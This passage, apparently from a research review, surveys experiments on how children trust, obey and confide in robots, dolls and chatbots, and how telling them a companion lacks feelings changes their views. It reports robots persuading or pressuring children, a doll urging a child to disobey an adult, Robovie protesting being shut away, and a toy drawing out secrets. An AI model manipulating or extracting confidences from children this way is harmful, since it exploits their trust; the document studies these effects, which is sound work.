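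Stower, Kappas and Sommer, in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* (2024), seem to report the opposite. They showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a robot and a human. For some children both informants were reliable, for others only the human was, and for others only the robot. When one had been wrong, the children preferred to believe the other. When both had been right, they leaned towards the robot. They tended to prefer the robot socially, and they picked the unreliable human, but not the unreliable robot, as acting on purpose. A child who thinks a robot's errors are never deliberate is unlikely to suspect that anyone designed it to mislead her.

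These results conflict less than they seem to, because the children faced different choices. In Li and Yow's study, each child heard from only one informant, a robot or a person, and could accept or reject what it said. The two groups could therefore show equal trust even if most of the children would have picked the robot when forced to choose. Stower and colleagues made children choose between the two. If both informants have always been right, accuracy gives a child no reason to prefer either, and a mild liking for the robot can determine which one the child chooses.

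The tolerance that Li and Yow found may also explain why Baumann's 3-year-olds were undecided. If young children hold errors against a person less than against a robot, the inaccurate woman keeps some of her credibility, which reduces the accurate robot's advantage. By 5, they hold errors fully against both people and robots. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, found a similar shift in two experiments in which informants gestured instead of speaking. Three-year-olds noticed who was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent human, while 5-year-olds chose based on accuracy.

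Some evidence doesn't fit this account. PsyPost's *young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* reports that the younger children in Stower's sample favoured the robot more than the older ones did. It also mentions that the study used videos and that the robots' novelty may have raised the children's interest. Video can't be the whole explanation, because Technology Decisions' *Competent robots preferred to incompetent human teachers* (2023) reports that Baumann's team also showed its informants on video, over Zoom, and its 3-year-olds had no preference for the robot.

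Studies with a robot in the room don't settle whether children prefer robots to people. In *Shall I Trust You?*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) had preschool and school-age children play in person with a partner, either a human or a humanoid robot, that gained, lost and tried to regain their trust. Overall, they found no substantial difference between the two partners. Three-year-olds tended to trust the human more and 7-year-olds the robot, which agrees with the Canadian results. Breazeal's and Geiskkovitch's live experiments compared robots only with each other, so they can't answer this question.

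The experimenter's question also matters. In *Do preschoolers trust a competent robot pointer?* (2024), a robot pointed at a toy in a transparent box while a human pointed at an empty one. When the boxes were opaque, 3-year-olds asked the robot for help more often than the human. So children of this age may ask an accurate robot for help and still hesitate to believe it over a person. In *Children's reliance on the non-verbal cues of a robot versus a human*, a speaker named one object and pointed at another. Children followed the pointing, but no more for a robot than for a human, although the researchers had expected them to trust a robot's words less.

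Small samples may explain some of these disagreements. Rebecca Stower, Natalia Calvo-Barajas and colleagues published a meta-analysis of children's trust in social robots in 2021, before most of the comparisons with people appeared. They searched 414 papers and found 20 studies they could combine, many of which had too few children to detect the effects being tested. They found tentative evidence that children trusted the competence of more human-like robots less, which is hard to reconcile with Brink and Wellman's finding. They also separated trust in a robot's competence from social trust, such as treating it as a friend. For social trust, the direction of the results seemed to depend on whether researchers questioned the children or observed what they did.

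Nearly all these experiments concern the names or locations of objects. In 2025 Xinyun Cao and colleagues applied the method to social and emotional claims, which are closer to what companions talk about, and examined whether a robot's appearance affects children's trust in it. A child can see that a robot is wrong when it calls a ball a chair, but she can't check by looking when a toy says that it missed her or that her friend is probably angry with her.

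### When a reliable partner starts making mistakes

In the usual task, one informant is always right and the other always wrong. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (2024), Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues tested a partner whose accuracy changed. They had 168 American children aged 4 to 7 play a word-guessing game over Zoom with either a Nao robot or a young woman, both shown in recorded videos. In each of eight rounds, the child saw a strange object and three possible names. The partner suggested one, and then the child chose. A child who ignored the partner would agree with it about 33% of the time.

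The children knew nothing about the partner's abilities at the start, but 61.9% accepted the robot's first suggestion and 60.7% accepted the woman's. The partner was right in the first four rounds, and agreement rose as the children saw this. From the fifth round on, every suggestion was wrong. After the first error, between 57% and 68% of the children in each group still accepted the next suggestion. After the second, agreement fell to between 25% and 43% in five of the six groups, which is about what guessing would produce. In the sixth group, the human partner had reacted to the errors with "ha ha I told you the wrong one", and only 7% still agreed with her.

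Two visible errors thus undid the effect of four correct answers. Older children were more sceptical than younger ones throughout the game, even while the partner was still right, and more sceptical than the 168 adults who played it in a second study. Overall, the children trusted the robot and the woman to a similar degree. But when the partner said "I am so sorry" after each mistake, older children trusted the robot more than the woman. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that the children may have heard the woman's apology as mere politeness and the robot's as sincere. The analyses of trust from round to round were exploratory, since the team had registered a plan to compare only single rounds. A language model can apologise fluently every time a user corrects it, and may then repeat the mistake, as the partner did.

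The game also gave the children feedback after each round. A bell or a buzzer sounded, a green or red mark appeared, and the experimenter told the child whether the partner had been right. Children lost trust quickly because someone pointed out every error. At home, a child gets no such feedback when a toy rabbit tells her that her dead goldfish will wake up.

### Voice assistants and chatbots

A post on OUPblog says that children might think of a talking machine as being like a calculator, which doesn't make mistakes, or like a toaster, which sometimes burns the toast. Work on voice assistants such as Alexa suggests that many children lean towards the calculator view. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which children aged 6 to 11 overestimated how intelligent these assistants are. It also cites a finding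 that older children are less inclined to see machines as human-like but more inclined to trust the information that machines provide. A 10-year-old may expect a speaker to have its facts right because they know it isn't a person.

Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch reported in 2022 that children considered a voice assistant a good source of facts but preferred to ask a person about personal matters, and that older children made this distinction more clearly. The distinction makes sense for an assistant that looks things up, but it is less clear that it holds for a companion that remembers what a child said yesterday and asks how her spelling test went. Ozturk and colleagues also cite work in which children's trust in an agent changed when they learned about its sources of information.

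Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, directly tested whether children believe a language model. In two workshops, 26 middle-school girls looked at screenshots of five ChatGPT answers and marked each as correct, incorrect or unsure. Three of the answers were wrong: a multiplication, a list of scientific papers, and instructions for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs. The girls marked these three answers as correct in 59% of their judgements.

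The instructions fooled the most girls, 73%, and some said they looked right because the steps were numbered. Others trusted the list of papers because it gave dates and the titles seemed related. Solyst and colleagues call this aesthetic legitimacy. When ChatGPT multiplied 32,874 by 34,918, the girls were impressed that it showed its working, although a model may not have reached its answer by the steps it displays. ChatGPT's answer was 1,147,010. The correct answer is more than a billion, and a rough check would have exposed the error, since 30,000 times 30,000 is 900 million.

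Few girls in one workshop tried the multiplication themselves, and 67% accepted the result. In the other workshop, some girls noticed something odd in the working and started to multiply by hand, and others copied them. In that group, 36% accepted the answer. Many of the girls had assumed that a computer could do whatever a calculator does, and one was shocked because she had thought there was "no chance it would get a math question wrong".

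The researchers chose answers they knew to be wrong and showed them as screenshots rather than in a conversation, so the 59% does not estimate how often girls accept errors in everyday use. Newer models make far fewer mistakes of this sort. The girls' reasons for believing the answers would still apply to these models, because they number their steps and show their working at least as neatly. The girls became more doubtful once the researchers had revealed the errors, so some of their overtrust came from inexperience.

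*AI just keeps guessing* (2025) cites research in which children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars readily caught ChatGPT's mistakes about them, while children faced with unfamiliar subjects were more likely to overtrust its answers. The same child can therefore seem sceptical or gullible depending on the subject.

### Obvious errors and fluent ones

The selective trust task shows that children as young as 3 can trust a robot less after it makes mistakes. It is much less certain that this protects them from a companion that is usually right. The task measures which speaker a child believes, but a child with a talking toy needs a different skill, which is deciding which of one speaker's statements to believe. If her toy rabbit has been right about colours, animals and the days of the week, she can reasonably conclude that it is a good source, and she will then believe what it says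 about the goldfish too.

A 5-year-old will probably also overestimate how reliable the toy is. Suppose it is right 99% of the time about things she already knows and 85% of the time about things she doesn't. She can catch only the first kind of mistake, so the toy will seem almost never wrong to her, even though it is wrong about one time in seven on the questions where she depends on it. These figures are invented, but a difference in this direction is realistic because language models make more mistakes on rare and detailed subjects than on common ones.

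A few experiments have used human informants who were only partly reliable. In 2007 Elisabeth Pasquini and colleagues compared pairs of speakers who had named familiar objects correctly 100%, 75%, 25% or 0% of the time. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate speaker even when both had made mistakes, but three-year-olds did so only when one had made none. So a 4-year-old would keep relying on a toy that is right three times out of four if the alternative is worse. This helps her choose the better speaker, but it doesn't help her spot the toy's wrong answers. A child alone with a toy also usually has no second speaker to compare it with, so she has to choose between the toy's answer and no answer. The first round of Flanagan's game suggests that most children will take the toy's answer.

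Confidence makes fluent errors harder to detect. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, tested how 96 children aged 4 and 5 weigh a speaker's confidence against past accuracy. The children preferred to believe a confident person over a hesitant one. When the confident speaker had been wrong before and the hesitant one right, older children were more likely than younger ones to favour the accurate speaker. If a synthetic voice sounds equally sure of everything, children lose the hesitation that might have warned them and can judge it only by its record, which they can rarely check. Companies could restore some of that warning by having the robot express uncertainty. Ozturk and colleagues cite a study in which learners adopted a chatbot's wrong answers less often when it did so.

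A companion robot also has advantages over an unfamiliar robot in a 20-minute experiment. Geiskkovitch and colleagues cite work by Kathleen Corriveau and Paul Harris in which 3- and 4-year-olds preferred information from a teacher at their own school to information from one they didn't know. A toy that a child has taken to bed for six months is familiar, and if it also responds attentively, it has the quality that children favored in Breazeal's experiment.

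On the other side, many of the toys on sale do make obvious errors, such as mishearing a question. If children react as they did in Flanagan's game, a toy that is plainly wrong twice in a row may lose credit for its other answers too, including some that sound plausible. This protection would weaken as the technology improves, because a better toy gives a child fewer mistakes that she can recognise. A good test would give children a companion for several weeks that is right 19 times out of 20, makes its errors on unfamiliar subjects and gets no correction from an experimenter. None of these experiments did that. (They also concern things that the child doesn't know, whereas experiments on conformity test whether she gives up an answer that she knows is right.)

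Ozturk's team came closest to using realistic errors. They had 115 students aged 8 to 18 build and test their own chatbots on a platform that rewrote some replies to be fluent but wrong, without showing this on the screen. It did so whenever a separate model classified the student's instructions as vague or inconsistent. Students aged 10 to 13 chose a more confident tone for their chatbots than those aged 14 to 18 did, but the two groups had only 24 and 15 members. Some of the younger students built chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose and still called them trustworthy, reasoning that a chatbot does what its maker built it to do. A child who says she trusts her toy may therefore mean that it behaves as she expects, whether or not what it tells her is true.

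## Experiments on whether children yield to a robot or confide in it

A child who knows the right answer may still repeat a robot's wrong one. She may think the robot has seen something she missed (informational influence), or she may not want to be the odd one out (normative influence). The standard experiment comes from Solomon Asch, who in the early 1950s seated one student among several actors and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The actors agreed on a wrong answer in 12 of 18 rounds. Although the correct line was easy to see, the students went along with the actors 32% of the time in those rounds.

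### Three robots and an easy question

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, replaced the actors in Asch's conformity experiment with three Nao robots. At a primary school in Plymouth, England, 43 children aged 7 to 9 took what the experimenter called an "eye test". Of these, 21 took it alone and 22 took it at a table with the robots, which all answered before the child and sometimes turned to look at the child for a second and a half. As in Asch's version, the robots agreed on a wrong answer in 12 rounds and gave the right one in six.

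The University of Plymouth reported that children scored 87% when they took the test alone and 75% when they sat with the robots, a difference of one or two mistakes per child. When children with the robots answered any of the 12 rounds incorrectly, they chose the robots' line 74% of the time. Each round had two wrong lines, so careless mistakes would have matched the robots only about half the time if both lines were equally tempting. Accuracy did not fall in the rounds where the robots were right, so the robots weren't simply distracting the children.

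The same robots that influenced the children had no measurable effect on adults. Vollmer and colleagues had 60 adults take the test alone, with three people or with three robots. Being with other people made the adults less accurate, and 83% of the mistakes they made in that condition copied the group. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the adults assumed the robots were malfunctioning or not advanced enough to answer correctly, and that Tony Belpaeme, who helped lead the research, thought the robots were "too toylike" to have much influence.

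The experiment had no comparison group in which children sat with other children, because it is hard to get several children to act a part convincingly, so it can't show whether a child yields more to robots than to classmates. The researchers also recorded only what the children said aloud, and a child who named the robots' line may still have believed that another was correct. The children may also have been deferring to the adult experimenter, who treated the robots as fellow participants. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that robots outside the laboratory will also have people or organisations behind them.

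These results seem at odds with Flanagan's guessing game, in which most children stopped following a partner after two obvious errors, because the robots here were wrong in two thirds of the rounds. One difference is that three robots gave the same answer each time. In Asch's experiments, conformity fell sharply if even one other person broke with the group. A child alone with a talking toy hears only one voice, but has nobody else there to disagree with it first.

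### A doll that approved of teasing

In *My Doll Says It's OK* (2018), Williams, Breazeal and colleagues used the doll My Friend Cayla, with a researcher controlling what it said. They asked 40 children aged 4 to 10 whether five kinds of behaviour were "OK" or "not OK". Two of the questions were moral, about teasing and hitting another child. The other three were about social conventions, such as standing up during story time or wearing a costume to daycare. None of the questions was about a fact, so the experiment doesn't show whether a doll can change a child's mind about something she knows.

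One group of children played noughts and crosses with an adult, another played with Cayla, and a third had no partner. The children then answered the same questions again. The adult and Cayla both said that everything was OK. The adult changed children's answers about conventions but had no clear effect on their answers about teasing and hitting, whereas Cayla changed the answers about teasing and hitting but had no clear effect on those about conventions. This pattern would be troubling if it held up, but only 12 children heard the doll, and its effect on conventions may have been too small to detect in so few. Some of the children may also have been testing Cayla. One child, called Jamie in the study, stared at the doll, answered "Not OK", looked at it again on the next question and then agreed with it three times in a row.

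The doll Cayla almost never got children to break a rule. A researcher gave each of 31 children a box with a treat in it, asked them not to look inside, and left the room for five minutes. Some children stayed with another adult, some with the doll and some with no partner. Once a minute, the adult or doll encouraged the child to look, starting with a remark about a surprise and ending with a direct instruction. Eight children opened the box, six of whom were with the adult. Children with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, about as long as those with no partner. Several told Cayla off, and one moved the box out of the doll's reach and said the doll was being "very naughty".

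Only eight children did this task with the doll. Even if one child in four would obey the doll, a group of eight would include at most one such child over a third of the time. But the contrast with the first task makes sense, because saying that teasing is OK carries no risk for a child, while opening the box means disobeying an adult who will soon be back. A companion may therefore have more influence where no adult has set a rule.

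Williams and colleagues also found that what children said about the doll did not predict what they did. A child they call Avery never agreed with Cayla and often scolded it, yet told the researchers afterwards that it always told the truth.

### Robovie's protest

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues introduced 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, to Robovie, a robot controlled by hidden operators. Robovie shook hands with each child, showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. During Robovie's turn to guess, a second experimenter came in and told it to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this wasn't fair because it hadn't had enough chances to guess. When the experimenter replied that it was just a robot, Robovie said she had hurt its feelings. At the closet door, it said it was scared of the dark.

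The researchers then interviewed each child for 50 minutes. The answers that bear on Robovie's protest varied with age.

| What the child said | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| Robovie was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90% | 100% | 73% |
| I would need to comfort Robovie if it said "I'm sad" | 83% | 93% | 67% |
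| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |

For comparison, 98% of the children said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet in a similar situation, and none objected to putting a broom there. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which the child had to give a moral reason and say the act would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time. By that test, 31% judged the treatment of Robovie immoral, compared with 74% for a person. But hardly any of the children said anything while Robovie was being put in the closet.

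So many children may agree with a robot's complaint that it was treated unfairly, at least when they have watched the event it complains about. The children in this study had seen the experimenter cut off Robovie's turn and could judge for themselves whether that was fair, but their only evidence that Robovie feared the dark was its own statement. It is unclear how much the complaint influenced them, since Kahn and colleagues didn't include a group in which Robovie didn't complain. They also repeated Robovie's words to each child and asked whether the child agreed, which may have encouraged the child to say yes. Robovie never asked the children to intervene, so the study can't show whether they would have acted on its complaint.

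Kahn and colleagues doubt that the children were only playing along. They cite work by Rachel Severson, a member of the team, who asked 7- and 10-year-olds whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. Children who said it had feelings generally denied they were pretending, although the same question did reveal pretence about a stuffed dog. The children in Kahn's study also rarely suspected a human operator, and 81% disagreed when an interviewer said that another child thought a person at a computer was controlling Robovie.

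The researchers see some value in a robot that objects. They argue that an 8-year-old whose robot obeyed every order might get used to treating it as a servant. But they admit that a robot's claim to moral standing is probably false. Part of this dilemma seems avoidable, because a robot can insist on its turn or refuse an order without saying that it is hurt or frightened.

A robot's apparent feelings can also change what a child does. In the pilot study *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues, 2025), 22 Paris schoolchildren designed a necklace with QTRobot, a small humanoid with a screen for a face. When a child held up a bead, the robot looked either happy or sad without speaking. Children swapped the bead 124 times out of 132 when the robot looked sad, and 15 times out of 132 when it looked happy. They may have wanted to cheer it up, or just taken a sad face to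 mean "wrong colour", a natural reading in a game built around the robot's reactions. If so, a red light might have worked as well. The children also gave up very little by changing a bead.

### Robots that argue

Vollmer's robots only stated an answer, and Cayla had five prepared prompts for the box, but a companion that runs on a language model can also argue. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 secondary school students each worked through a geometry problem with a Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. The problem was of a kind they knew from class, and in the critical part every student said something that pointed towards the correct solution. The robot then proposed a wrong solution and defended it. Three students yielded at once, 11 yielded after a debate, and eight did not yield.

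That is 64%, although with so few students the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The comparison with Vollmer's adults is still striking, because these students were closer to adulthood than to the age of 7. But the tasks were very different. It takes more effort to check a geometry argument than to see which of two lines is longer, so the students had better reason to think that the robot might be right. González-Oliveras and colleagues also had no group that debated with a person or just took more time to think, so some students might have changed their minds without a robot.

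Among students who gave in during the debate, doubt about their own answer and trust in the robot seemed to rise together. The researchers suspect that the wrong argument sounded objective because the robot spoke in a neutral tone and showed no uncertainty. They also suggest that students who often use chatbots may resist less. Both ideas are hypotheses for later studies.

Furhat followed a plan that the researchers had set in advance. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) describes a Pepper robot that used a language model to choose its arguments. The robot had instructions to persuade people, apparently adults, to change how they had allocated some money. It gave reasons in almost every attempt, usually suggested small changes, and never harshly criticised anyone's decision. A child would probably find this harder to recognise as pressure than a doll telling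 her to open a box. With two people, though, the robot stopped trying to persuade them despite its instructions, even when they asked for its opinion. An instruction not to persuade children might be just as unreliable.

Belpaeme asked what would happen if robots suggested products to buy, but none of these experiments tested that with children. The nearest evidence comes from a 2010 study of food packaging, in which Christina Roberto and colleagues gave 40 children aged 4 to 6 pairs of identical snacks, one with a cartoon character on the packet. The children tended to think the snack with the character tasted better, though the effect was weaker for carrots than for sweets and biscuits. A favourite toy that talks can also respond to a child's objections, so its recommendation seems likely to be at least as effective, but this would need to be tested.

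### Telling a robot a secret

Cindy Bethel and colleagues tested whether children aged 4 to 6 would actually tell a robot a secret, rather than whether they said they could trust it with one. An investigator told each child a made-up secret and asked the child not to share it. During a break in a game of follow-the-leader, a humanoid robot and an adult each tried to get the secret out of the child with a series of questions. According to Williams and colleagues' summary, children were as likely to tell the robot as the adult, and needed about as much prompting.

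This experiment qualifies the reassuring result with the box. Children who would resist a doll's instruction to do something forbidden may still answer its questions, even if an adult has asked them to keep quiet. Talking probably feels less like disobedience, and a child can give away a secret in one unguarded sentence. A parent's warning not to tell strangers might not help if a toy asked where the spare key was or why the child's father had moved out, since the child may not regard the toy as a stranger.

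Researchers at the University of Cambridge have studied whether such openness could help identify children who are struggling. Gardner (2022) describes an experiment in which 28 children aged 8 to 13 each spent 45 minutes with a Nao robot. It asked about happy and sad memories from the past week, then went through standard questionnaires on mood and anxiety. The children and their parents had already filled in a questionnaire online. Some children told the robot things they had not reported before. Nida Itrat Abbasi, who led the study, suggested that children might see the robot as a confidante because "they feel like they won't get into trouble".

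*Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children?* (2022) reports that children with the fewest signs of difficulty answered the robot more positively than they had answered online, while those with more signs of difficulty answered it more negatively. The researchers suggest that the robot may have helped troubled children express their true feelings. But they grouped the children by their answers to a mood questionnaire that the robot itself had asked. A child having a bad day would be more likely both to be placed in the troubled group and to answer the robot's other questions more negatively than she had answered online on an ordinary day. This could explain some of the difference even if the children were no more candid with the robot.

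In a follow-up, *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (Abbasi, Laban and colleagues, 2024), 40 children talked to a Nao robot over video in three sessions at least a week apart. The children's opinion of the robot improved or stayed the same, and girls rated it more highly as a confidante than boys did. The children's answers distinguished those with lower wellbeing from those with higher wellbeing among both boys and girls in the first session, but only among boys in the second. A robot that is useful for screening in one session may therefore be less useful in a later one.

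Confiding in a robot can protect a child who is afraid to tell an adult that someone is bullying or hurting her, but only if it leads to help. In the 2022 study, a parent and members of the research team watched every session from an adjacent room, and the Cambridge researchers intend such robots to alert mental health professionals, not to replace them. A child who confides in a toy in her bedroom may not reach anyone who can help. Saha and colleagues cite a study in which companion chatbots failed to respond appropriately in nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises and referred the user to support in only 10%. A child may not try again if the chatbot responds by changing the subject.

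Confiding in a robot also makes a child easier to influence. If she tells her toy that nobody played with her at break, a model that can draw on that conversation could use it to persuade her to stay and talk. A human confidant could misuse the same knowledge, but a toy can collect it every evening, and people she has never met may have access to its records.

Passing everything on to the parents would not solve this. A child may stop confiding if she knows her parents will read her words, and if one of them is hurting her, a report to that parent could put her in danger. The Cambridge robot could avoid some of this problem because professionals were involved from the start. A company that invites children to confide in a toy would need similar professionals to receive what they say.

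### From one session to months at home

Some features of the experiments make it doubtful that a talking companion could sway a child far more in six months than a scripted robot can in 15 minutes. The robots were new to the children, and novelty wears off. Abbasi and colleagues cite studies in which children responded less socially to a robot tutor over repeated meetings or grew bored with robots at their school. Hidden operators also made several of the robots much better listeners than the toys on sale, which mishear children and interrupt them. Finally, an adult had introduced each robot as part of an official activity, which may have given it some authority.

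Other differences point the opposite way. Williams and colleagues think rapport was the main reason the adult got children to open the box, and they expect a doll's influence to grow with the time a child spends with it. At home, rapport with a toy can build over months, often with no adult in the room. A companion also may not need two others to back it up. In *Impact of robot size and number on human-robot persuasion* (2024), the 73 participants, who were probably adults, were more receptive to a single robot than to a group.

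An experiment with five prompts could also easily miss a small influence that adds up with repetition. If a toy made ten requests a day and a child gave in to one in 50, she would give in about six times a month. These numbers are invented, and she might learn to ignore repeated requests. But giving in that often would matter to a family if the requests were for purchases or for another half hour before bed.

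Few researchers have followed children for long enough to settle the question. Kühne, de Jong and Barco (2025), in *Robots as social companions?*, surveyed 400 children aged 8 and 9 in five waves. They found no consistent link over time between how much a child saw a social robot as a companion and how strongly the child felt its social presence, the sense that someone is really there. This counts against the idea that companionship steadily strengthens that sense. The study doesn't show whether the children became more or less willing to do what a robot said.

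The short experiments show that some children of 7 to 9 will repeat a robot's obvious mistake, and that some younger ones will tell a robot a secret they were supposed to keep. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens. They also can't establish how children would respond to more harmful requests, because researchers can't ethically make such requests. The worst thing Williams and colleagues had their doll ask anyone to do was look inside a box, and they wouldn't even train a child to play the human partner.

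## Experiments on telling children what the machine is

Machine disclosure means telling a child that a companion is a machine and explaining what it lacks, such as feelings. For example, when a toy rabbit says it gets lonely at night, a parent can tell the child that the rabbit is a machine and doesn't get lonely. Researchers have tested whether disclosure changes what children believe about a robot and how they feel about it.

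Early attempts had little effect. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Jacqueline Kory Westlund and colleagues introduced a robot to children once, either as a machine or as a friend, before a ten-minute game. The two groups gave similar answers about whether the robot could think or feel, and differed only slightly in where they looked. In other studies, children who watched someone program a robot still thought it had free will, and children who were told how a robot worked and got to control it still felt it was a companion.

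Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* that these explanations may have been about the wrong thing. A child can accept that people built a robot and control it, and still believe that it has feelings. So they told children specifically that the robot couldn't think or feel.

### Fourteen explanations in twelve minutes

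Researchers analysed the answers of 144 children aged 8 and 9 from six Dutch primary schools. Each child spent about 12 minutes with a Nao robot, which chatted, acted out sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An adult sat beside them and interrupted 14 times. She talked to half the children about something unrelated to robots, such as how many colours there are, and explained to the other half what Nao lacked. After Nao asked about the child's favourite colour, for example, she said that machines don't like or dislike anything. She also turned Nao to face the wrong way, so that the child could see it carry on as if nothing had happened. Nao said the same things to both groups.

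A second researcher then asked the children how far various statements applied, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

| What the statements were about | Unrelated remarks | Explanations about Nao |
|---|---|---|
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Nao thinks, chooses and has emotions | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| It felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| I can trust Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 |
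| I feel close to Nao | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The explanations clearly changed what children said about Nao's mind. Some children may only have been repeating the adult, who had told them that robots can't think on their own shortly before the questionnaire asked whether Nao could. But a second scale, with wording less similar to the adult's, also showed a large drop, from 3.53 to 2.22. Children who had heard all 14 explanations still placed Nao at only 6 on average on a nine-point line from human to machine, compared with 5 for the other children.

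Van Straten and colleagues report that the children's closeness to Nao didn't change. They measured closeness with statements such as "Nao is a friend". The average score fell by 0.14 points, but given how much the children varied, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of about 0.4 to a rise of about 0.1. So the explanations may have made the children feel somewhat less close to Nao without the experiment detecting it.

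Trust fell by 0.44 points but remained high. The statements about trust concerned whether Nao was honest and could keep a secret, so they don't show whether the children would have believed fewer of its answers to factual questions. The children may have thought Nao was less honest in general, or they may have felt that it had hidden from them what the adult revealed.

Some of the explanations would be wrong for a toy that runs on a language model. The adult said that Nao could only say what was already in its computer. When Nao asked the child to choose between two foods, the adult suggested answering "pizza", which was neither of them, and Nao had no suitable reply. Such a toy would answer sensibly, so a parent who tried this at home might convince the child that the toy really does understand. It is therefore safer to explain that the toy has no feelings than to point out how badly it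 talks.

### When the robot explains itself

Van Straten's team had chosen an adult to give the explanations partly because a robot that describes its own limits seems to know something about itself, which might undermine the message. They later tested a robot that gave the explanation itself. In *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot that either told them it was a machine without human psychological capacities or didn't mention the subject. Children who were told this felt less close to the robot and trusted it less. The analysis suggested that they felt less close partly because they saw it as less human-like.

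This seems to contradict the earlier result for closeness, but the later experiment had nearly twice as many children and could detect a smaller loss. The message may also have more effect when the robot delivers it. Either way, the result is useful because a toy can describe its own limits when no adult is in the room.

The team also tested what happens when children know that a person is controlling the robot. In *The wizard and I* (2022), 168 children aged 7 to 10 met a Nao whose operator was either hidden or out in the open. Those who knew about the operator thought Nao was less autonomous and less human-like, but the experiment found no difference in how close they felt to it or how much they trusted it. A child may therefore trust a robot, and perhaps tell it secrets, even when she knows that a person is behind it. If a toy's conversations go to a company or a parent, she probably needs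 to be told exactly who can listen.

The effect of a disclosure may also depend on which abilities children still think the robot has. In *The Minds That Matter*, 6- to 9-year-olds in the United States rated identical-looking robots after hearing different descriptions of them. In one experiment with 96 children, a robot described as unable to understand or feel anything scored 1.27 out of 3 for how much children wanted to be its friend. A robot that could feel happy, sad or love but couldn't understand things scored 1.98, about the same as the 2.03 for a robot that could understand, remember and make choices but had no feelings. The children thought the robot with feelings was nicer, but they would rather learn from the one that could understand.

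So a companion might be able to deny having feelings without losing much appeal, if children think it is clever. The children only saw pictures of these robots, though. It is also disputed whether a language model understands anything, so the most appealing description may not be honest.

In a doctorate on this work, van Straten concluded that robots may be able to offer children the benefits of friendship without "deceiving" them (University of Amsterdam, 2021). The experiments mostly support this, since even well-informed children rated Nao as something like a friend. Van Straten also questioned whether such friendships are desirable, which an experiment on disclosure can't settle.

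### A friend-like chatbot and one that states its limits

Older children mostly use text-based companions rather than robots. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 online, each with a parent. Everyone read two short conversations in which a student complained to a chatbot that classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. One chatbot spoke like a friend, saying "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The other mentioned in its first reply that AI doesn't experience feelings, never called itself "I", and made general remarks about what many students feel. Both encouraged the student to raise the problem with the group.

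The adolescents chose the chatbot they would prefer for themselves, and the parents chose for their child. Among adolescents who preferred one chatbot or liked both equally, 67% chose the friend-like chatbot and 14% chose the one that stated its limits. Parents were more cautious, but 53% still chose the friend-like chatbot and 29% chose the other. The adolescent figures leave out the 27 who didn't want to chat with either chatbot and the few who were unsure. Including them lowers the friend-like chatbot's share among adolescents to about 60%.

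On five-point scales, the adolescents on average rated the friend-like chatbot as more human-like (4.03 against 3.30), more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64) and emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83). They probably also found it more helpful (4.29 against 3.88), although Kim and colleagues conclude that stating limits makes a chatbot seem less human without making it seem less helpful. The gap in helpfulness is wider than the gap in trust and is at least three standard errors. It fell short of significance only in a statistical model that adjusted for the adolescents' background.

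Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the one that stated its limits. The difference in anxiety was 6.4 points on a scale where most young people score between 40 and 60. Their parents also rated their family relationships as worse. Their relationships with other children were worse than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally, but not clearly worse than those of adolescents who preferred the limit-stating one. Parents' reports of depression showed no clear link with either preference.

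Only about 35 adolescents preferred the limit-stating chatbot, so the size of these differences is uncertain. The study also can't show that anxiety or trouble at home caused the preference. But it suggests a problem with letting users choose a companion's style, because the adolescents most likely to depend on a friend-like companion may also be the most likely to choose one. Leaving the choice to parents wouldn't reliably prevent this, since more than half of them also chose the friend-like style.

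The experiment also varied tone along with honesty. The limit-stating chatbot mentioned its lack of feelings only once, and otherwise differed from the friend-like one by being cooler and more impersonal. Adolescents who disliked it may have disliked that tone. A chatbot can ask "Want to talk about it?", as the friend-like one did, without claiming any feeling. A fairer test would have included a third chatbot that was warm and personal but never said it cared or was proud. The adolescents were also reading somebody else's conversation, and they might respond differently to a chatbot that talked with them about their own day.

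### A robot that points to the wrong cup

In the experiments on disclosure, children learned the truth from an adult, from the robot or from seeing its operator. Children can also find out for themselves that a robot is misleading them. In *Could social robots facilitate children with autism spectrum disorders in learning distrust*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) had a Nao robot mislead 40 Chinese children aged 5 to 8, half of them autistic. The experimenter hid tokens under two of three cups but told the child that there was only one. Nao pretended to check, pointed at the empty cup and said that the token was there. Nao won the token if the child chose that cup, and the child was right if they chose either of the others.

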